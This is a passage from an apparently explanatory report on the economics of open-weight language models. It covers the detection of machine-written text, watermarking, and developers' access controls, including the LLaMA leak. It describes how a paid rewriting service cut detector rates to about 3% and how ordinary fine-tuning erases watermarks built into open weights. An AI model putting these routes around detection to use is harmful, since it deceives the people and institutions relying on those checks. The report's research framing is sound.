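The cheap model is also weak. Karpathy compares talking to it with talking to a kindergartener. Copying a more capable model takes more weights and much more text, and the number of operations grows with both. Our World in Data puts GPT-4's training data at almost 13 trillion tokens. METR notes that tricks that speed up a 124-million-weight model may do nothing for one with hundreds of billions of weights. In earlier work, Gundlach and his colleagues found that the gains from new algorithms grow with the size of the computation. If so, published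 research may save a rich laboratory proportionally more than it saves a student.

### Starting from somebody else's checkpoint

A published checkpoint removes the cost of pretraining altogether. Apertus, the open Swiss model, has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight per token, so Apertus needed about 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. With H100s at $3 an hour and 35% utilisation, the final run alone would cost about $15 million. Fine-tuning the same model on 10 million tokens, or about 7.5 million words, takes 1.5 million times fewer operations and would cost about $10 at the same rates. Real projects cost more because people make mistakes and chips sit idle, but fine-tuning is still far cheaper than pretraining.

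Fine-tuning can work with so little text because the checkpoint already has the grammar, facts and reasoning from pretraining. The new examples mostly change which of these the model uses, and in what style. For example, according to Willison, the first version of nanochat used about 24 gigabytes of web text for pretraining and only 21,400 examples in its last fine-tuning stage.

Memory used to be a bigger obstacle than computing time. When software adjusts a weight, it usually has to store a more precise copy of that weight, the latest correction and two running averages of earlier corrections. A common setup uses 16 bytes in all for each weight. Adjusting every weight in a 70-billion-weight model takes over 1.1 terabytes of memory, more than a server with eight 80-gigabyte chips can hold.

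Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft introduced a way around this in 2021, called low-rank adaptation or LoRA. Most of a transformer's weights sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. Suppose one such matrix, $W$, has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and so 16,777,216 weights. LoRA leaves all of them alone. It trains two thin matrices instead: $B$, with 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and $A$, with 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Multiplying them gives a full-sized table of changes, which the software adds to the original:

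$$W' = W + BA$$

The two thin matrices have 65,536 values each, so there are 131,072 to train, or 1/128 of the original number. The rank, 16, limits how complicated the changes can be, because every row of $BA$ is a mixture of the same 16 rows. This is enough for many purposes, such as a new style, a specialist subject or a different policy on what to refuse. Ordinary fine-tuning tends to do better when the model has to learn a lot of new material.

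For this one matrix, memory use falls from about 268 megabytes to 36, since each frozen weight takes only two bytes. Computation falls by only about a third, because the software still has to run the text through the frozen weights and send the error back through them. The thin matrices also make a small file that people can share without the model. In 2023, Tim Dettmers and colleagues at the University of Washington combined LoRA with a compressed copy of the frozen weights and fine-tuned a 65-billion-weight model on a single chip with 48 gigabytes of memory.

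Some documented projects have cost very little. In early 2025 Niklas Muennighoff of Stanford University and colleagues made s1, a model that works through problems step by step. They fine-tuned all the weights of a 32-billion-weight Qwen model from Alibaba on 1,000 questions, with worked reasoning collected from Google's Gemini. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, about seven chip-hours, or $21 at $3 an hour. On competition mathematics s1 beat OpenAI's o1-preview, a leading reasoning model a few months earlier, by up to 27%. The $21 excludes the work of choosing the 1,000 questions from a pool of 59,000, as well as Qwen's pretraining on about 18 trillion tokens, which cost around $8 million by the formula.

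In September 2025, DeepSeek reported in *Nature* that turning its base model, V3, into the reasoning model R1 had cost about $294,000 in computing. That was about 5% of the cost of V3 itself, which was about $5.6 million without counting staff or earlier experiments. Anyone with a base model of similar quality could have started at that point. DeepSeek then used 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1, to fine-tune six smaller Qwen and Llama models. This distillation let DeepSeek train the small models without repeating the trial and error that had produced R1's answers.

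The 5% figure is probably too low for newer models, because developers have since put more computing into the training that follows pretraining. Much of that training requires the model to write out long attempts at a problem, and Denain and Wu assume that this uses chips far less efficiently than pretraining.

Distillation from a closed model costs whatever its developer charges for the answers. In 2023 another Stanford team bought 52,000 examples from OpenAI for under $500 and spent under $100 fine-tuning Meta's smallest LLaMA on them to make Alpaca, a passable chatbot. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's more recent disclosure that MiniMax took more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. If each answer was 2,000 tokens long and cost $15 per million tokens, a typical price for a good closed model in 2025, the answers would have cost about $390,000. The length and price are guesses, but even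 several times that amount would be small next to MiniMax's $141 million for research computing.

Denain and Wu looked for signs that copying lets follower companies spend less on experiments. If it does, final training runs should take up a larger share of those companies' research computing. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.AI doesn't, so Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive. A company that copies its rivals may also spend the savings on its own experiments, in which case the share would not reveal the copying.

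### Fitting the model into memory

Someone who has the weights still needs a machine that can hold them. The memory required is the number of weights times the bytes per weight. At the usual 16 bits, or two bytes, the largest GPT-2 needs about 3 gigabytes, which any recent laptop has. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would need 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits, or seventy chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Moonshot publishes them as a 1.56-terabyte download, which fits on twenty of those chips.

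The difference comes from quantization, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the software rounds each weight to the nearest one available. In K3's format, each group of 32 weights shares a scale. If the scale is 1/32, a weight of 0.088 is 2.8 times the scale. The available values on either side are 2 and 3, so the software stores a 3, which it later reads back as 0.094. The shared scale takes 8 bits per group, which brings the average to 4.25 bits per weight. K3's download averages about 4.5, presumably because Moonshot kept some parts at higher precision.

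Rounding every weight like this makes a model somewhat worse, especially below four bits. Moonshot reduced the damage by simulating the rounding during fine-tuning, so the weights adjusted to it. Because K3's weights are already rounded, a hobbyist who makes a "4-bit version" gets a file of about the same size.

The weights alone need at least twenty chips. K3 also needs memory for the text it is processing, which can be up to a million tokens at a time. The chipmaker AMD (2026) tested it on eight MI355X chips, which have 288 gigabytes of memory each, or 2.3 terabytes in total. Moonshot has not published a minimum, but it recommends 64 or more chips for a service with many users, according to the hosting company Northflank.

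K3 uses only 104 billion of its weights for each token, which reduces computation but not the memory needed, since the next token may use different weights. An owner could keep the weights on a disk and read in the roughly 58 gigabytes each token requires. A fast consumer drive reads about 7 gigabytes a second, so each token would take about eight seconds and a 500-word answer about an hour and a half. Keeping the most-used weights in memory would help somewhat, but ordinary home computers are still too slow for K3.

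People can run much smaller models well on their own computers. In November 2026 Willison wrote about running Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B on his laptop. Its 27 billion weights need 54 gigabytes at 16 bits each, but only about 14 at four bits. OpenAI designed the smaller of its two gpt-oss models to work in 16 gigabytes of memory, and the larger one, with 117 billion weights, to fit on a single 80-gigabyte chip. Willison has also run a 4-billion-weight model on his iPhone, and he expected the 561-million-weight chatbot from the first nanochat to fit on a Raspberry Pi, an inexpensive computer.

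People who want a larger model can rent the chips. Twenty-four H100s in three servers would hold K3 and cost about $72 an hour at nanochat's rate, almost exactly what Karpathy's January run cost. The cost per token depends on how many people share the machines. A million tokens would cost $400 if one person received 50 tokens a second, but $4 if a hundred people each received that speed from the same chips. Serving software can share the chips this way because a chip that has fetched a weight from memory can use it for many users' text at once.

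*The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026) cites an estimate by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that a million tokens from a model at GPT-3's level cost $60 in 2021 and $0.06 in 2024. The $60 was OpenAI's price for GPT-3, and the $0.06 was a hosting company's price for a small Llama model that Meta had given away. Nicolas estimates that prices generally fall about tenfold a year, and Epoch AI's 2025 estimate is about thirteenfold. Both figures apply to a fixed level of ability, and people who always want the best model pay far more.

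Smaller models also let the same supply of chips run more agents. A report listed in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory on AI chips shipped through 2027 could support between 33 and 171 million frontier-model agents at once, or billions of agents based on efficient open models.

A host handles its users' text, which is a drawback for anyone with something to hide. Someone who wants complete privacy has to give up the savings from sharing a host with other users, and so pays closer to $400 than $4 per million tokens for a model of K3's size. Running a model privately costs nothing extra if it is small enough for a laptop.

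### Who can now afford what

Very few organisations can now pay to build a frontier model. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. These figures include running Claude for customers, so they are not the price of one model. The company posted a net loss of $23.3 billion for that quarter on revenue of $17 billion. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, mostly on infrastructure. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip.

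Nothing in the open ecosystem makes up for lacking that much money. Free code and datasets lower the cost of each experiment, but frontier companies use them too, and respond by running larger experiments. In 2024 Epoch AI projected that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. As of July 2026, Poleg's chart showed no run reaching that amount, but it covers only models with published estimates and may miss the most expensive ones.

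Companies and public institutions with tens or hundreds of millions of dollars have gained more. Judging by Denain and Wu's percentages, MiniMax's final runs cost around $32 million over a year and Z.AI's around $27 million, and both companies produced widely used models. The Apertus team trained a fully open model for a sum that many governments could afford. Organisations of this size can pay for a large training run but not for years of unguided experiments, so published research is very valuable to them.

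Universities, small companies and organised criminals can't pretrain anything competitive, but published weights let them skip that step. Running K3 privately costs about $1,700 a day in rented chips, or about $630,000 for a full year. Adapting K3 with LoRA costs at least as much per hour as running it, because the chips still have to hold the whole frozen model during training. The same groups could fine-tune a model of around 30 billion weights for tens of dollars and repeat the job every week.

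Someone with a laptop can run a capable smaller model privately for the cost of the electricity, and can rent a server to fine-tune it for less than a monthly phone bill. They could also train a GPT-2 model from scratch for $40, but would have little reason to, except to learn how it works, because far better models are free to download.

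## Does publishing a text generator help people detect machine-written text?

Some researchers have argued that publishing language models makes machine-written text easier to detect, even though it also makes such text cheaper to produce. The Brown students gave this as one of their reasons for releasing OpenGPT-2. The main evidence for the argument came from Grover, the system whose code they had adapted. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) built Grover to write fake news articles and then turned it into a detector. It separated its own articles from human ones with 92% accuracy, compared with 73% for the best alternatives, and the team concluded that releasing generators was critical to defending against them.

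### How Grover writes and detects news

Grover has the same architecture as GPT-2 and comes in three sizes, with 124 million, 355 million and 1.5 billion weights. It differs mainly in its training data. Zellers's team gathered 120 gigabytes of articles from 5,000 news sites and kept each article's domain (the site's address), date, authors and headline along with the body text. A Grover user can choose which publication to imitate and which headline the article has to support, whereas GPT-2 only continued whatever the user typed.

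Each of these five fields has an opening and a closing marker. To fill in a missing field, the software gives the model the known fields in a fixed order, followed by the missing field's opening marker. The model then generates tokens until it generates the closing marker. In one example, the researchers supplied a domain, a date and a headline about a link between vaccines and autism. Grover generated the body, then an author's name, and finally a more realistic headline to replace the original.

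The model must handle any combination of known and missing fields, so during training the code randomly splits each article's fields into two groups, and the model predicts one group and then the other. The order within each group is fixed, so the model has to learn only $2^5 = 32$ arrangements of the five fields instead of all $5! = 120$ orderings.

Paid raters found Grover's propaganda more trustworthy than propaganda written by people. They scored 100 articles of each kind on a three-point scale. Articles from propaganda sites averaged 2.19, while the versions Grover wrote from the same metadata averaged 2.42. Grover's imitations of mainstream news scored lower than the real articles.

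The detector is built from the same network as the generator. The team put a special token at the end of each article and added a layer that uses the network's internal numbers at that token to classify the article as human- or machine-written. They then fine-tuned the network on labelled articles, starting from a checkpoint 100,000 training steps earlier than the generator's so that the two would not be identical.

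The test imitated the position of a social media platform, which can find any amount of real news but has few confirmed fakes from a particular source. The whole collection of real articles up to March 2019 was available for training. Each detector was then fine-tuned on 5,000 articles by Grover and 5,000 by people, all from April 2019. Guessing would score 50% on the test, which used 8,000 other articles and the generator settings that made detection hardest.

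| Detector | Weights | Accuracy against the 1.5-billion Grover | Against the 355-million Grover | Against the 124-million Grover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grover | 1.5 billion | 91.6% | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| Grover | 355 million | 79.5% | 91.0% | 98.7% |
| GPT-2 | 355 million | 70.1% | 77.2% | 88.0% |
| BERT (Google) | 340 million | 68.0% | 78.9% | 93.7% |
| Grover | 124 million | 71.3% | 79.4% | 90.0% |
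| FastText | 11 million | 63.8% | 65.4% | 70.0% |

The headline comparison overstates Grover's advantage, because every rival was much smaller than the largest Grover. The largest Grover scored 91.6%, and the best rival scored 70.1% in the results table (Zellers and colleagues give 73% in their abstract). About 12 points of this 21.5-point gap disappear when Grover is cut to the same size as GPT-2. The remaining nine are a real advantage, though some of that may come from Grover's training on news, which GPT-2 lacked.

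Accuracy fell below 81% whenever the generator was larger than the detector, even when both were Grover models. A platform using a medium-sized public model as its detector would therefore struggle to detect text from someone with a larger private model.

The team also tested detection when a platform has very few examples from the model it wants to catch. A detector trained on 16 to 256 articles from the largest Grover, with the rest of the 5,000 from the 355-million-parameter version, was about 78% accurate. Without the smaller model's articles, accuracy stayed near 50%. This is the paper's best evidence that releasing a weaker model helps people detect a stronger one. But the detector learned from the weaker model's articles, which a developer can publish without the weights, as OpenAI did when it released GPT-2 samples in May 2019.

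### Why machine-written text leaves a trace

Text generators usually exclude very improbable next words, because these tend to derail the text. Grover used nucleus sampling, a common method that keeps the most probable words until their combined probability reaches a threshold $p$ and discards the rest. Suppose the candidates for the next word are "bank" with a probability of 0.60, "river" with 0.25, "road" with 0.12 and "moon" with 0.03. If $p$ is 0.96, the software keeps the first three, which add up to 0.97, and never writes "moon", though a person occasionally would.

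One such choice proves nothing, but the evidence accumulates quickly. If a person's words fall inside the permitted set 96% of the time, the chance that all $n$ words of a human text do so is

$$0.96^n.$$

The chance is about 1.7% for 100 words and about one in 700 million for 500 words. Grover's words always fall inside the set.

A detector can use this only if it can estimate where the boundary lies, which depends on the generator's probabilities. Another Grover model assigns similar probabilities, but BERT, which learned to fill in missing words from the text on both sides, assigns quite different ones. Zellers and colleagues suggest that this is why BERT did worse as a detector, although it beats models of Grover's kind at many other language tasks.

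Text generated with the threshold turned off can be detected for a different reason. A model learns from human text, but when it writes, it continues from its own text. An odd word early on makes the next words odder, so the article drifts further from normal writing as it gets longer. Detection was hardest with light truncation, which limits this drift without excluding too many words.

OpenAI's experiments with GPT-2 fit this account. A classifier that only counted words and word pairs detected the largest model's unrestricted text with 74% accuracy. When OpenAI limited GPT-2 to the 40 most probable words at each step, the same kind of classifier reached 93%.

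### The case for publishing Grover

In *Why We Released Grover*, published in The Gradient, Zellers argued that existing generators could do little damage because they made mistakes over the length of an article and needed a lot of human labour to stay on message. Zellers also argued that anyone with serious intentions could build their own, since the largest Grover had cost only $35,000, with about $10,000 spent on gathering the data and $25,000 on two weeks of using Google's chips. Researchers needed the weights themselves, in Zellers's view, because a restricted demonstration would either fail to stop misuse or hamper work on defences.

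The team published the two smaller models for anyone to download and asked researchers to apply for the largest, which more than 30 teams received. In September 2019, after other large models had become public, the team dropped the application form. Zellers had never liked the vetting, which took a lot of time and followed rules the team had made up on its own. Another group with a larger generator could easily choose different rules. Zellers wanted the research community to agree on norms, and suggested that reviewers might study a smaller model and vote on whether to publish the full checkpoint.

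Zellers argued that serious adversaries would build a generator larger than Grover. If he was right, defenders would be using Grover against the kind of generator it detected badly. It was most reliable against people who used Grover itself or something smaller, and the release gave those people their generator. In Zellers's favour, the Grover detector recognised articles by GPT-2 with 96% accuracy without having trained on any, so it did work against at least one model from another laboratory.

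Publishing a detector also helps people evade detection, because they can test a text before posting it. The *Grover* project page (2019) acknowledges that strong detectors of disinformation would also be strong generators of it, and that Grover's accuracy might fall in practice.

In November 2019, OpenAI published a detector alongside the full GPT-2. It caught text from the largest model about 95% of the time. OpenAI had built it by fine-tuning RoBERTa, Facebook's improved version of BERT, on GPT-2's output. RoBERTa is not a text generator, and the versions OpenAI used had at most 355 million weights, yet in OpenAI's tests they detected GPT-2's text better than GPT-2 models of similar size did. This weakens the claim by Zellers and colleagues that the best detector is the generator itself. The two teams used different generators and training sets, so it is hard to say why they got opposite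 results. Plentiful training examples probably helped OpenAI's detector. Zellers and colleagues also raised Grover's accuracy to 98% by training it on more examples.

OpenAI found that larger models' text was harder to detect, and that training a detector on that text made the detector more reliable. The output of the models it was withholding was therefore useful to defenders, who needed samples of the text but not the models' weights.

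### Why 95% is not enough

OpenAI did not think 95% accuracy was good enough for a detector to be used alone. People write most of the texts on a typical news site or forum, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms.

Suppose a platform checks a million articles, of which 1%, or 10,000, are machine-written. A detector that catches 95% of them raises 9,500 correct alarms. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the 990,000 human articles (an assumed figure), it raises 49,500 false ones. The share of alarms that are correct is

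$$\frac{9{,}500}{9{,}500 + 49{,}500} \approx 16\%.$$

In August 2019 OpenAI wrote that a working detection system would probably need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy on a variety of generated text, while existing methods reached the low to mid-90s in percentage terms. At 95% accuracy, a detector would misclassify 50,000 of a million articles, compared with 1,000 at 99.9%.

| Machine-written articles caught | Human articles wrongly flagged | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
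|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 9,990 | 990 | 91% |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 9,999 | 99 | 99% |

Of the detector's two error rates, the false positive rate has by far the larger effect on how many alarms are correct. If a detector missed half the machine-written articles but flagged only 0.01% of the human ones, 98% of its alarms would still be correct. The mix of articles matters too. If half the million were machine-written, 95% of the 95% detector's alarms would be correct.

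A weak detector can also be useful for judging an account instead of a single article. The Middlebury Institute found that Grover missed most text from the institute's extremist versions of GPT-2 but almost never flagged human writing. Suppose it catches 2% of machine-written posts and wrongly flags one human post in 10,000. It would flag about ten posts from an account with 500 machine-written posts, and none from most human accounts of that size. An investigator could reasonably suspect the first account, even though the detector missed about 490 of its posts.

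### Using open models to catch closed ones

Grover could detect a model's text only after training on thousands of examples from that model or a closely related one. After ChatGPT appeared in 2022, detectors had to handle text from many companies' models, most of them closed. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) showed that two small open-weight models could detect machine-written text without any such training.

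Their method starts from the surprise of each word, which is $-\log$ of the probability that a language model gives it. Machine-written text tends to have low surprise, but surprise alone is a poor test because it also depends on the subject. For example, the researchers asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara who is an astrophysicist. Without the prompt, "capybara" and "astrophysics" are very improbable so close together, so a test based only on surprise classifies the answer as human-written.

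Binoculars corrects for this by asking how surprising a machine's text would be at the same point. It uses two versions of Falcon, an open-weight model with 7 billion weights: the raw text predictor and the version that follows instructions. If $q$ is the probability from the instruction-following version and $r$ the probability from the raw one, the score of a text with words $x_1, \dots, x_L$ is

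$$B = \frac{-\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log q(x_i)}{-\sum_{i=1}^{L} \sum_{v} r(v) \log q(v)},$$

where $v$ runs over the whole vocabulary at each position. The top line is the surprise of the actual words. The bottom line is the surprise one would expect if the raw version of Falcon had been choosing them. People usually choose more surprising words than a machine would in the same place, so their texts score higher. The capybara text had an average surprise of 2.20, but the expected figure was about 3.0, which gives a score of 0.73. Anything below about 0.90 counts as machine-written.

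Binoculars detected over 90% of ChatGPT's output across news, creative writing and student essays, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 0.01% of human texts. In the million-article example, about 99% of the articles it flagged would be machine-written. It also detected text from Meta's Llama 2, which Ghostbuster, a detector trained specifically on ChatGPT's output, could not do reliably.

This is a good argument for having some open-weight models. The calculation needs the probability of every word in the vocabulary at every step, and companies that sell access to closed models usually don't provide all the probabilities. But it doesn't need the weights of the model that wrote the text. Two modest Falcon models, which few people would call dangerous, were enough to detect text from a much more capable closed model.

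Later work has built on the method, including *VietBinoculars* (2025), which adapts it to Vietnamese, but other detectors are now more accurate. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) ranks seven detectors by their accuracy at fixed thresholds. The commercial detectors Pangram and GPTZero came first and second, with 0.982 and 0.909. The open-source ImBD tied with the commercial Originality.ai at 0.897, and Binoculars was among the open-source methods below them.

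### How well current detectors work

Early commercial detectors often mistook human writing for machine-written text. Hans and colleagues cite Weixin Liang's 2023 finding that these detectors flagged 48–76% of English test essays by non-native speakers. The best current detectors do far better on ordinary human writing. *Synthetic Sources* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human texts or on texts from three recent frontier models.

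Two hundred texts are too few to settle the matter. Even with no errors in 200, the true false positive rate could be as high as 1.5%, at the 95% confidence level. In the million-article example, that would mean nearly 15,000 false alarms, more than the number of machine-written articles.

*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test. Pangram flagged none of 9,687 English texts written by people, so its false positive rate on similar texts is probably below about 0.03%, which meets the standard OpenAI set in 2019. It caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts. One of the paper's authors works for Pangram, but an independent test had a similar result. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) ran Pangram and GPTZero on 306 abstracts of academic papers from 2013 to 2015, before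 ChatGPT existed, and neither detector flagged any.

Karr and colleagues also had Gemini 3 Flash, whose weights Google has never published, write new abstracts from the text of each paper. Pangram detected about 97% of these and GPTZero about 85%. Pangram evidently didn't need the weights to detect the model's text.

Detectors also have to handle text from models newer than themselves. Desai and colleagues collected 1,000 news articles published after every model they used as a detector had been released. They had no certain record of who had written the articles, so the best available check was whether the detectors agreed. The leading models agreed with Pangram on 93–98% of the articles. This is encouraging, but two detectors can make the same mistake.

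Outside controlled tests, detectors disagree more. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compares an earlier version of Pangram with GPTZero on 1,000 newspaper articles, half of which Pangram had flagged. GPTZero classified 108 of those 500 as human-written and flagged 10 of the other 500. GPTZero's tendency to miss machine-written text, which Karr and colleagues measured, seems the likelier explanation for most of the 108, though Pangram may have been wrong about many of them.

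Mixed authorship is a harder problem. Karr and colleagues asked Gemini to improve the prose of real abstracts, as a researcher with weak English might. Pangram flagged 64% of the edited versions from 2013–15 and 80% of those from 2023–25, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. These flags correctly identified machine-shaped wording, but they could not establish whether a person had done the research and thinking, which is what a university usually wants to know. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very low false positive rates for both detectors on essays from before ChatGPT, but GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when "mixed" and less confident verdicts were counted as AI use.

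Deliberate rewriting defeats both products. Karr and colleagues put the machine-written abstracts through a commercial service that rewrites text to avoid detection. For the 2023–25 papers, Pangram's detection rate fell from 86.5% to 3.4%, and GPTZero's from 61.6% to 3.9%. The researchers tested only one service and didn't check whether the rewritten abstracts still made scientific sense, so some may have been useless. Even so, a student who openly uses AI to polish an essay is far more likely to be flagged than one who has AI write it and pays to disguise it.

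These results also weaken the objection that publishing detectors would help people evade them. The rewriting service evaded Pangram and GPTZero even though both keep their models private. Customers can query a commercial detector as often as they like, which gives a rewriting service much of the feedback it would get from the weights.

### Watermarks in open weights

A watermark avoids some of these difficulties by deliberately adding a trace to the text. In the most common design, a secret key selects part of the vocabulary at each step, say a quarter of the words, and the software slightly raises the probability of these "green" words. Readers don't notice the change, but somebody with the key can count the green words. In a text of 200 words, about 50 would be green by chance, with a standard deviation of about 6. If 100 are green, the count is about eight standard deviations above the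 number expected by chance.

Google watermarks the output of its closed models by adjusting how the software picks words. With an open-weight model, the user runs that software and can leave the watermark out. A developer who wants an open-weight model to produce watermarked text has to build the watermark into the weights, for example by training the model to imitate watermarked text.

Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, tested whether such watermarks survive the changes people ordinarily make to a downloaded model. They watermarked the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 and set the detector to mistakenly flag 5% of unmarked texts. The results below are for a watermark the model learned by imitation.

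| Change to the model | Watermarked texts that the detector caught |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| Rounding the weights to 4 bits | 98–99% |
| Deleting half the weights | 98–100% |
| Averaging equally with the unmarked original | 50% |
| Fine-tuning on general web text with LoRA, 2,500 steps | 52% |
| Fine-tuning all weights on general web text, 500 steps | 35% |
| Fine-tuning all weights on general web text, 2,500 steps | 22% |

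Rounding or deleting some of the model's weights does little harm to the watermark because these methods are designed to preserve the model's behaviour, which includes the watermark. Fine-tuning on ordinary text teaches the model to write without the watermark, even if the person doing it isn't trying to remove it. Other watermarks in the test held up somewhat better against some changes, but none survived full fine-tuning on web text.

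Newer methods have made watermarks more durable. In *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026), Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues trained a watermark to survive merging, in which people combine the weights of several models into one. Simulating merges during training raised detection by 25 percentage points on average with one popular merging method. But ordinary fine-tuning still cut detection from about 98% to 15–25% for text on the subject of the fine-tuning and to 28–40% for text on other subjects.

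*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) reports the strongest results so far. Its method changes only the model's last layer, which converts the model's internal numbers into a score for each word. The changed layer groups contexts by meaning and favours a different set of words for each group, so a paraphrase tends to keep part of the signal. At a 1% false positive rate, the method detected nearly all unmodified text. After another model paraphrased the text, detection was 91% for Llama 2 and 79% for Mistral's 7-billion-weight model. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on the Alpaca examples left detection at 100% for news-style text but cut it to 70% for answers to instructions, which are what most chatbot users want.

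OpenStamp also requires the developer to keep the model's original last layer secret, because its detector compares that layer with the watermarked one. The developer therefore has to check texts for other people, and cannot add the watermark to a model that is already public. Anyone who objects to a watermark can use one of the many capable models without one. Watermarks could still identify a lot of casual use, since most people have no reason to avoid them, but they are unlikely to identify text from people who are trying to avoid detection.

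### What release adds now

Zellers and colleagues were right that models that write well also tend to be good at recognising machine writing. Desai and colleagues asked 72 models to judge who had written a text, using a plain prompt and no special training. On a sample of 860 documents, OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, was right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. The best 2026 models were right about 94% of the time on the same sample. Across 61 of the models, detection accuracy correlated strongly with general ability (0.94).

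People can use a language model to detect machine-written text without having its weights. The best detectors in the test were closed models, and anyone can send them a text through an API. GPT-6.1 Sol, a closed OpenAI model, cost $27 per 1,000 documents, against $376 for Pangram at its list price. People who would rather train their own detector can buy a closed model's output. In 2019, Zellers had reason to worry that defenders would have nothing to work with if developers kept their generators private, because OpenAI was offering researchers only a limited demonstration. Paid access to the best models has largely removed that problem.

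Open weights still help in some ways. A school that isn't allowed to send pupils' essays to an outside company can run an open-weight detector on its own computers. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model in the test, scored 83% on prose, compared with 75% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the year before. That is still too low to justify accusing anyone. Researchers also need weights to study how fine-tuning affects detection, as Gloaguen and colleagues did with Llama 2. An older or smaller model is enough for most of this work.

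Publishing a model's weights also rules out some detection methods. As Hans and colleagues point out, a developer can watermark or record everything a model writes only if it controls the model. A developer that keeps such records could check a suspicious article against them, even after some rewriting. Once people run the model on their own machines, the developer has no records of what they generate and at best a fragile watermark. There is still a good case for having some open models to build detectors from, but detection is now a weak reason to publish the weights of a new, more capable model.

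## How can a developer limit access, and how well do the limits hold?

A developer can limit who uses a model, or for what, in four main ways. It can keep the weights and let people use the model through a service, admit only users it has checked, send the weights to approved applicants, or publish them under a licence that forbids some uses.

| Control | Whom the developer checks | What it can take back | What enforces the limit |
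|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Anyone it chooses, often just a payment card | An account, a feature or the whole model | The developer's servers |
| Vetted-user programme | Each organisation, its purpose and its security | An account, a feature or the whole model | The developer's servers and a contract |
| Gated download | Each applicant, once | Legal permission, but not the file | A contract and the courts |
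| Licence with use restrictions | Nobody | Legal permission, but not the file | The courts |

### Hosted access

OpenAI moved to hosted access with GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. In June 2020 it offered the model only through an API, with a waiting list that lasted until November 2021, and it reviewed customers' products before launch. OpenAI gave three reasons: the API would earn money, few others could run a model with 175 billion weights, and the company could respond to misuse.

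In 2022, Shevlane made a general argument for structured access, in which a developer controls how users interact with a model so that people can benefit from its safe uses without getting its dangerous ones. Earlier debates about GPT-2 had treated release as a question of which information to publish. A developer can provide structured access by keeping the model on its own servers, where it can restrict what people do with the model and stop them from modifying or copying it. Both are necessary because anyone who can modify the model can remove the restrictions.

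AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that used GPT-3 to continue whatever story a player typed, was an early test of these limits. In 2021 OpenAI found that some players were generating sexual stories about children, and it told Latitude, the game's maker, to stop them. Latitude added a filter that also blocked harmless sentences, such as one about an 8-year-old laptop, and players were angry that staff might read their private stories. Some moved to NovelAI, a rival launched that June, which used open-weight models from EleutherAI that OpenAI could not control.

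Hosted models still attract a lot of misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including a network of fake dating apps and systems for monitoring dissidents. The users behind these operations all got past Anthropic's controls at first, but the company could see what they were doing and close their accounts. The report covers only the misuse Anthropic noticed, so the total is unknown.

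Control over the servers also lets a developer weaken a model without telling the user. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it announced hidden limits on requests for help developing competing AI models. Willison (2026) quotes its explanation that the software would make Fable 5 less effective, for example by altering the user's prompt, instead of visibly switching to another model. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Within two days it had apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), but it said it would continue to downgrade some requests. Even rare hidden limits are a problem for outside researchers, because a researcher who gets a poor answer cannot tell whether the model is weak or the developer has interfered.

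### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion weights. The 13-billion-weight version had less than a tenth as many weights as GPT-3 but beat it on most of the tests Meta reported, which made it attractive to researchers with little hardware. Meta licensed the models for non-commercial research only. Academics, governments, civil-society groups and company laboratories could apply for the weights, and Meta decided case by case.

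On 3 March, a week after the announcement, an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted a BitTorrent link to the weights, which let people copy the files directly from one another's computers. The four models totaled about 235 gigabytes. Meta had copies removed from GitHub and Hugging Face, but it defended its release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness and kept accepting applications for access.

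Programmers built on LLaMA almost immediately. By 10 March Georgi Gerganov had written software that ran the smallest version on a MacBook. In June two US senators wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to criticise how the company had handled the release. In July Meta let almost anyone download Llama 2 and use it commercially. By then the restrictions on the first version protected very little, though Meta might have released Llama 2 this way even if they had held.

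A gated download becomes riskier as the number of recipients grows. Suppose each recipient independently has a 0.5% chance of leaking the weights. The chance that at least one of $n$ recipients does so is

$$1 - 0.995^n,$$

which is about 22% for 50 recipients and over 99% for 1,000. Checking applicants lowers the 0.5%, but a programme meant to serve the whole research community has to admit a lot of people.

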